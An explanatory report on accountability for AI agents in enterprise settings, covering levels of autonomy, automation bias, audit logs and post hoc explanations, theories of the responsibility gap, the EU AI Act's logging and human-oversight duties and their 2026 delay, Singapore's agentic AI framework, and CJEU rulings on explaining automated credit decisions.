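# Responsible autonomy in enterprise and safety-critical AI: accuracy, interpretability and accountability

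## Autonomy, interpretability and accountability

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Organisations now let agents make decisions that employees used to make, and have to decide how much explanation, record-keeping and human control those decisions need. For example, an online retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and either sends the money or refuses. It might refuse even though the kettle was broken.

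When a retailer's AI agent wrongly refuses a customer's request, accuracy, interpretability and accountability are separate concerns. The agent's automation precision, which many studies call accuracy, is how often it gets such cases right when it acts alone. The retailer can estimate this by having staff decide a sample of old cases afresh. Interpretability concerns whether anyone can tell why the agent refused the customer. Even if an agent is right in 98 of 100 cases, the reasons for all its decisions may be unclear. Accountability concerns who answers for the mistake. However accurate or interpretable the system is, the retailer, the firm that built the agent and the clerk on duty could each blame the others.

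### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding each step. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, as when an agent drafts a refusal and a clerk sends it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends refusals itself while a supervisor watches and can step in. At full autonomy, the agent decides and acts, and nobody is in a position to correct individual decisions.

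In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) divide the range more finely, by the role that remains for the user. The user here is whoever gives the agent its task, so in the refund example it is the retailer's staff, not the customer.

| Level | User's role | Control the user keeps | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs all the work; the agent helps on request | A clerk decides and asks the agent to summarise the order history |
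| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Clerk and agent split the queue, and the clerk can rewrite any draft |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, perhaps with no way to take over directly | The agent runs the queue and asks the clerk how to treat an odd claim |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles | The agent pays small refunds alone; a clerk confirms anything over £200 |
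| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent decides every claim |

Older phrases such as "human in the loop" do not map neatly onto these levels. At level 4, a human is in the loop for a £300 refund but not for a £15 one. At level 5, the observer can shut down the whole agent but cannot change an individual refusal. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but worry that a disengaged approver will approve requests without checking them.

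They also insist that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's ability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every refund, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. To measure the level, they propose running an agent on test tasks with no help, then adding human involvement in stages until its score passes a chosen threshold. The least involvement needed to pass determines the level, so the result depends on how much accuracy the tester requires.

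The word "autonomous" is also misleading because, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum*, philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. If the retailer says that its agent refused the refund "autonomously", it hasn't explained who chose to deploy the agent or set its permissions.

### Automation bias

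Human oversight protects customers only if the overseer can catch the system's errors. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), effective intervention requires an overseer who understands enough to see when to act and has the power to do so. A clerk whose screen shows only "refuse: high risk" lacks that understanding. A supervisor may see the whole file but have no power to intervene beyond sending a note to the software team, and may still be blamed.

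Even people who have both tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

Wrong advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy when they believe it comes from an AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the readers believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions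 were simulated, so these figures show how people respond to supposed machine advice but provide little evidence about any product in a clinic.

Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. The effort needed to correct an error also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The refund clerk faces the same problem if approving takes one click and disagreeing means filling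 in a form. Approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully as they are asked to approve many actions, makes the problem worse.

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this works. But the clerk then has to do the whole job again, so the retailer loses much of the saving it hoped for.

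### Rules, explanations and logs

The retailer can best find out why the agent refused a claim if the model is interpretable, meaning that a person can read and check its decision rule directly. For example, if the rule is to refuse any claim that arrives more than 30 days after delivery, anyone with the rule and the order record can rerun the case and get the same refusal. This proves what produced the refusal, but not that 30 days is a fair limit or that the delivery date in the database was right.

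Many AI systems have no explicit rules for people to read. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, contrasts older expert systems, whose stored rules people can inspect and correct, with neural networks, whose knowledge is spread across a large table of numerical weights. An engineer can run test cases through a network and observe the outputs, but nobody can look up what it has learned or what it has failed to learn, which Matthias considers more important.

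For such systems, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision and may not match what caused it. The refund agent might write that it refused because of the customer's unusual return history. Staff can test that claim by rerunning the case with a clean history. If the agent still refuses, the history was not needed for the refusal. Without such a test, staff learn only that the system can produce a plausible explanation.

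Explanations do not reliably help people check an AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but also that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

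An audit log records what a system did, when, with what inputs and on whose authority. It can prove, for example, that an agent refused a claim at 14:02 after reading a particular order record, under the customer-service department's credentials, but only if the log is complete and nobody could have altered it afterwards. It does not show why those inputs led to a refusal.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) trace two historical senses of "account": the figures an estate's steward kept for an auditor, and the story an official told an assembly to justify his conduct. A log is an account in the first sense, and a post hoc explanation is one in the second. An investigator usually wants both, in order to check the explanation against the log.

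### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to give an account of a decision and bear the consequences. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of the term. They adopt a description in three phases. First, the accountable party gives information about what it did. Next, the party entitled to an answer questions it. Finally, someone judges the conduct and may impose a sanction or order a remedy. In the kettle example, the retailer's head of customer service would explain the refusal, the customer or a regulator would dispute it, and someone with the power to do so would order a refund or a change to the process. Publishing the logs would cover only the first phase.

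Responsibility is a broader idea than accountability. It can mean a duty to do a task or a link between someone's conduct and a past failure. Several people can share responsibility, whereas management practice usually makes one named person accountable for each activity. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. For example, an engineer might be responsible for a badly chosen refund threshold, the head of customer service accountable for the refusals that followed, and the company liable to the customers. EU law also distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it in its work.

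Matthias argues that some machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be held responsible for what the machine does. Responsibility, on this view, requires control, so people are responsible only for what they could know about and choose. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Neither rule works for a machine that learns in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the fault because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Better engineering could not eliminate such errors,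 because the lift learns by trial and error.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. It applies less well to a refund agent whose model stays fixed, though the agent's makers still cannot predict how it will handle every message.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there are too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. The model case is a lorry driver who, through bad luck alone, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to walk away, and the parents may demand an answer. If the lorry drives itself, its engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to the death, and each then owes an answer. The answer need not be technical, and may consist of saying what precautions one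 took and that they failed.

Answerability restores less than Matthias says is missing. Matthias discusses moral blame and legal liability together, and answerability settles neither. However, it means a retailer cannot refuse to answer the customer on the ground that its model is opaque.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries instead that blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and control passed abruptly to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. They pulled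 the nose up when they needed to push it down. French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Before the crash, Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly American, rather than legal liability. The pattern does not always hold. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer.

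That exception is the basis for the reply that people are often quite ready to blame the machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, cite several experiments that found this, but their own four experiments mostly support Elish. Participants considered a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, they assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human, even when they imagined themselves as that human. Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see the AI as less free to act otherwise. The cases were imagined, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. Still, a clerk who approves an agent's refusals is in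 much the same position as the human in that team.

### The supposed trade-off

There are serious objections to a retailer insisting on readable rules and human review of every decision. Matthias argues that tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simple, verifiable programs, and that few people would accept leaving them undone. Kiener, who rejects the responsibility gap, agrees that the best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to understand. Human review also takes time and sometimes defeats the purpose of the system. For example, if a machine diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist, requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would end the service.

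The check may even make the decision worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* cites, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but again they did not clearly beat the AI alone. The strongest form of the argument is that safeguards also harm people, such as the patient whom a simpler model misdiagnoses or the customer who waits a week for a clerk to confirm what the agent got right in a second.

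Much of this argument rests on assumptions that may fail in a particular setting. One is that a readable model must be less accurate than an opaque one, which a study of kidney allocation tests directly. The argument also takes into account the delay from human approval, but not whether the approver reads what is on the screen. If the approver doesn't, the delay has no benefit. Defenders of safeguards also assume that an agent's stated reasons are its real ones, that a full log will show who was at fault, and that courts and regulators will hold whoever had control liable.

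A retailer can make an agent safer without inspecting its decisions one by one, though both sides tend to assume that safety requires this. It can narrow the agent's permission scope, the set of systems and operations the agent may use, to limit the damage a bad decision can do. Or it can rely on deferral, in which the agent handles the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a person. Deferral works only if the agent is unsure about the cases it would get wrong.

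## The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". The provider must build in automatic logging, make the output clear enough for deployers to interpret, and give a person the means to override and stop the system. The deployer must assign a competent person to do this. None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

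Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 400 applications. It uses an AI agent, bought from a software firm, that reads each CV, scores the applicant out of 100, emails a rejection to everyone below 50 and books interviews for the top 20. One applicant ran a family farm for six years. The agent finds no management job title in the CV, scores the applicant 41 and sends the rejection.

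The software firm is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and the chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the whole Act with the 2026 changes marked.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, essential services, law enforcement and employment. The employment entry includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the chain's agent.

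Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, software that looks for tumours in scans can qualify as a medical device. The 2026 amendment clarified what a safety component is. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that controls a lift's brakes would count, but software that shortens the wait for the lift normally would not. The EU also moved machinery into the part of Annex I that covers cars and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that part, and the laws for each sector must include equivalent requirements instead.

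A system with an Annex III use is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. The provider must document its assessment of the risk and register the system. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. An agent that scores job applicants profiles them, so it cannot be exempt.

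The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A newsletter-writing tool would not be high-risk just because it used the same language model as the hiring agent. But if the chain told a general office agent to rank applicants, Article 25 would make the chain the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor must then hand over technical documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A line in the terms of service might be enough to exempt the vendor, and the chain would then have duties it could hardly meet without the vendor's help.

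### What the provider must log and explain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

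The hiring agent's provider therefore has to decide what counts as an event. It could log only that application 217 received a score of 41 and a rejection at 09:14, or it could also log the model version, the text the agent extracted from the CV, the scoring criteria, each use of another program and whether a recruiter opened the file. The fuller log would let an investigator find out whether the agent missed the six years on the farm when it read the CV, or read them correctly and gave them no weight. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which favours the fuller log but does not clearly require it.

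Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but it does not require an interpretable model. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks, the input data it needs, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The hiring agent's provider should explain what a score of 41 measures and, if it knows that the agent undervalues self-employment, disclose that too.

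These instructions go to the employer. A rejected applicant would have to rely on Article 86 or on data protection law for an explanation.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Together, they must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

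| What the overseer must be able to do | What the recruiter would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | To know that the agent may misread self-employment, and to notice if it rejects everyone from one region |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A reminder that a precise-looking score can be wrong, and time to read the CV |
| Interpret the output correctly | To see which parts of the CV led to the 41 |
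| Disregard, override or reverse the output | To put the farmer on the interview list and withdraw the rejection |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | To halt the emails halfway through and see who has already received one |

A human on the loop may be enough to satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control. Under Article 14 alone, the chain could let its agent send rejections unattended, but data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

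Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who has to clear 400 files by Friday and needs a director's signature to reverse a rejection lacks at least two of these. The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Before using such a system in the workplace, an employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives.

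Under the same article, the employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider holds. If the hiring agent runs on the software firm's servers, the firm may hold most of the logs, so the employer needs a contract that gives it access to them. A discrimination claim may also last longer than six months, so the logs could be deleted before it is resolved.

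Under the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union, a provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two figures applies, and the 2026 amendment extends this to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. At the 3% rate, a supermarket chain with a turnover of €4 billion could be fined up to €120 million, and a small software firm with a turnover of €8 million up to €240,000.

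The companies pay these fines, not the recruiter, and the farmer receives none of the money. Who enforces the rules depends partly on who made the underlying model. If the software firm also developed the language model inside its agent, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the firm, while national authorities still supervise the supermarket chain.

### The 2026 delay

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started to apply. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for Annex I products by 12. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26.

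The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and several of the national enforcement authorities were late, and because compliance was proving more expensive than expected. The missing standards matter because a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without one, the hiring agent's provider would have to guess how detailed its logs should be, and might have to rebuild them if a regulator disagreed.

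Employers already use hiring agents, so postponing the high-risk duties leaves the applicants they reject in the meantime without these protections. The duties also exempt any system already on the market when they start to apply, including later copies of the same type and model, unless its design changes significantly. If the software firm sells its first hiring agent in November 2027, the chain could buy an identical one in 2029 and the duties would bind neither company. Postponing the start date therefore gives providers more time to bring exempt systems to market. Frequent updates may limit this advantage, since replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, but the amendment does not settle that point. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

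The case for delaying Articles 12 to 14 is reasonable, because providers need technical detail that did not exist. It is much weaker for most of the duties in Article 26, which the EU could have let start on time. A supermarket chain, for example, does not need a European standard to choose a competent recruiter, keep its logs for six months or tell applicants that an AI system is ranking them.

It also relaxed a related duty. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument in autumn 2027 for another delay.

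### Can people do what Article 14 requires?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people usually cannot catch a system's mistakes, contrary to Article 14's assumption that a well-equipped person can. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven, including the Commission's draft of the AI Act, required human involvement to be "meaningful".

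None of these seven documents precisely defines "meaningful", but Green finds three recurring conditions. The reviewer must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must not rely on it too much. All three are in the final Article 14, and Green cites evidence against each.

The freedom to disagree with a system helps only if people disagree in the right cases. American judges who receive risk scores for defendants often detain people despite recommendations for release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green cites further evidence that explanations do not reliably help reviewers. People still rely too much on a system's output after training and explicit instructions to check it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

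Green's explanation is that overseeing an algorithm is harder than the task it replaces. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Oversight can also conflict with the reason for using the algorithm. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that a court has no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any decision. Similarly, the supermarket chain bought the agent to avoid reading 400 CVs, but a recruiter has to read them all to check every score properly.

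Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame downwards. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and a legal duty of oversight could strengthen it. The software firm could argue that its agent gave the farmer only a provisional score, and that a trained recruiter had the power to change it.

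Instead of these policies, Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before they adopt it. If people cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the agency should improve or abandon it.

Defenders of Article 14 can fairly reply that Green accepts better design may help, for example by having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, or by requiring written reasons for an override. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Other articles of the Act require risk management, suitable data and adequate accuracy, so human oversight does not entitle a provider to sell a poor system. The chain, not the recruiter, pays the fine if it appoints someone without the training or authority for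 oversight.

That answers the complaint about blame better than the complaint about ability. Article 14 requires the provider to enable a recruiter to notice and correct errors, but it does not set a proportion of errors that recruiters must catch. Providers of hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to test this before sale. The closest equivalent to Green's proposal is Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before first use. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, but not to a supermarket chain hiring a warehouse manager. The deployers it covers do not need public approval.

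The chain should not assume that its recruiter is an effective check, given the evidence Green cites. It could test this by slipping CVs with known scoring errors into the queue and counting how many the recruiter corrects. The Act does not expressly require such a test, but a regulator could reasonably ask for one.

### Agents that take many steps

The Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and decisions that influence virtual environments, so it includes agents. But much of Article 14 suits a system that produces one output, such as a credit score, which a person then accepts or rejects. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out outside assessments. This list doesn't affect the hiring agent, because its provider assesses the system itself.

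The hiring agent reads a CV, scores it, sends an email and books interviews. It makes its mistake about the farmer when reading the CV, but the recruiter may see only the score. By the time anyone objects, the agent has sent the rejection. The recruiter can change the score and send an apology, but the farmer may have taken another job. Stopping the agent is also more complicated than switching off a scoring tool, because it may have emailed half the applicants and booked some of the interviews.

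A regulator could deal with most of this under the existing wording. Article 14 ties oversight to the level of autonomy, and Article 12 ties logging to the system's purpose, so both could support a requirement to log and control individual steps. The Commission has to publish guidelines on these articles and could use them to settle the matter. For now, each provider has to decide which steps need a log entry and which need human oversight.

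Singapore has written guidance for this problem, which is voluntary and carries no fines. The ministry statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the framework on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it and has since revised it using feedback from more than 60 companies. The latest version, 1.5, is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published on 20 May and updated on 5 June.

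IMDA recommends that organisations decide which actions need human approval by considering each action's stakes and whether it is reversible. It treats payments, permanent deletion and sending communications as irreversible, so the supermarket chain should have a person approve the rejection emails but could let the agent read and sort CVs alone. If nobody is available to approve, the agent should not act. IMDA also prefers hard limits to written instructions, so withholding access to the email system is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

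In the framework, Dayos, an automation company, describes applying this approach to its internal IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This lets reviewers focus on cases where a mistake would be hard to repair.

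The advice on logs is more specific than Article 12. Organisations should record each step of an agent's work, prevent anyone from deleting records of failures, and give every agent its own identity with a person or department answerable for it. Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. The step-by-step logs showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information available to it. The testers could then write more precise instructions. IMDA warns, however, that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

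IMDA also addresses part of Green's objection by telling organisations to track how often human reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they spend on each one. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes is probably not reading them. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the recruiter is careless or that the agent is usually right.

X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, is the framework's closest match to the hiring example. Its customers' recruiters approve the shortlist and the final selection, and they see each candidate's score with the reasons for the ranking. X0PA trains them to recognise when the agent misinterprets an unusual career, as happened to the farmer. The design is sensible, but the account includes no figures for how often recruiters overrule the agent or how often they are right when they do, so it isn't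 evidence that the oversight works.

An employer in the EU that adopted these measures now would have more than a year of records on how its recruiters behave by December 2027, when Article 26 is due to apply. Those records would be better evidence of competent oversight than a training certificate.

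## Credit refusals and the right to reasons

People in the EU can already demand an explanation when an automated system refuses them credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives them this right, so they do not have to wait for the AI Act. The leading judgment on the right concerns a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit ratings, made the assessment. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

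CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose more. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. Vienna's city council had to enforce the ruling, but it decided that CK already had enough information, although the company had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a proper explanation must contain. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won. The case then had to go back to Vienna to be settled, because the CJEU only interprets EU law.

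### What the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Even when the system is complex, the company must give a concise, intelligible explanation that lets the person tell which of their data it used.

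The court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22 to contest certain automated decisions and give their own point of view. They cannot do this properly without knowing the reasons.

For the same reason, handing over the algorithm is not enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced each value. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

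### A worked example

Suppose a bank decides on a €5,000 loan automatically, using three inputs. An applicant gets one point for every €20 of monthly income, loses one for every €10 of monthly debt repayments, and loses 20 for each payment missed in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, repays €300 and has missed one payment:

Score = 2,000/20 − 300/10 − 20 × 1 = 100 − 30 − 20 = 50

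The bank refuses the loan. It could explain the refusal in several ways.

| Explanation | What the bank writes | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | "You did not meet our lending criteria, which take several factors into account." | Nothing |
| Probably lawful under the GDPR | "Our system refused your application because you scored 50 and needed 60. Income adds points, while debt repayments and missed payments remove them. We used an income of €2,000, repayments of €300 and one missed payment. The repayments cost you 30 points and the missed payment 20." | Check the three figures and dispute any that are wrong |
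| Counterfactual | "With a monthly income of €2,200 and everything else the same, you would have passed." | See how far the application fell short, and perhaps apply again later |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept one as sufficiently transparent and intelligible, but did not require one.

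A bank can produce counterfactual explanations without an interpretable model, which is their great advantage. It reruns the case with a different income and sees whether the result changes, as the retailer's staff could rerun a refused refund with a clean returns history. To explain the original refusal, however, the bank must use the same version of the model and start from the original inputs, so it needs an audit log that records both.

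A true counterfactual can still leave out the most important information. The applicant would also have passed with €100 less in monthly repayments, or with no missed payment. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, a letter that mentions only income hides the bank's error, so the bank should list the data it used as well. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee later approval, because the bank may raise its cut-off before the applicant finds a better-paid job.

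### Trade secrets

Even short explanations reveal something about the scoring rule. An applicant who learns that €200 more income or €100 less in repayments would have been enough can work out that the bank weights a euro of repayments twice as heavily as a euro of income. A competitor with enough refusal letters could reconstruct the whole rule. The secrecy argument therefore has some merit, though it is much stronger for a formula than for a list of the applicant's own data.

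Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

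There were also clear signs that the company's account to CK was false. The score it gave her suggested that she was a good credit risk, but the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The CJEU held that she could obtain the actual profile and an explanation of why the two results differed. She could also check that the data about her were correct.

But she has no automatic right to all the information she would need to verify the company's explanation. To let her check it, the expert had recommended giving her a list of the scores the company calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could contain other people's data, so a court or authority would have to look at it first. A customer who never complains to a court or authority has to rely on the company's own account of how it reached the result.

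### When a score counts as a decision

CK's right to an explanation depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A credit agency can object that it only supplies a number and someone else makes the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had taken that position in an earlier case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

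The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not do so because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

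The ruling affects whether an agency may produce such scores at all, as well as what it must explain. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind, even if the person does not object, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that makes it.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

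Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The German court thought that only a national law on scoring could authorise SCHUFA's work, but seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the German court. Without a valid exception, SCHUFA would breach the GDPR even if it explained its scores well.

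The ruling does not cover every credit score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. A bank whose staff regularly lend to people with low scores could argue that the score does not determine the outcome, though the CJEU did not say how often they would have to do so. The bank would need records of how often its staff depart from the score, and having a clerk click "confirm" on each refusal should not be enough.

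Article 86 of the AI Act could help applicants when a person makes the final decision. As adopted in 2024, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

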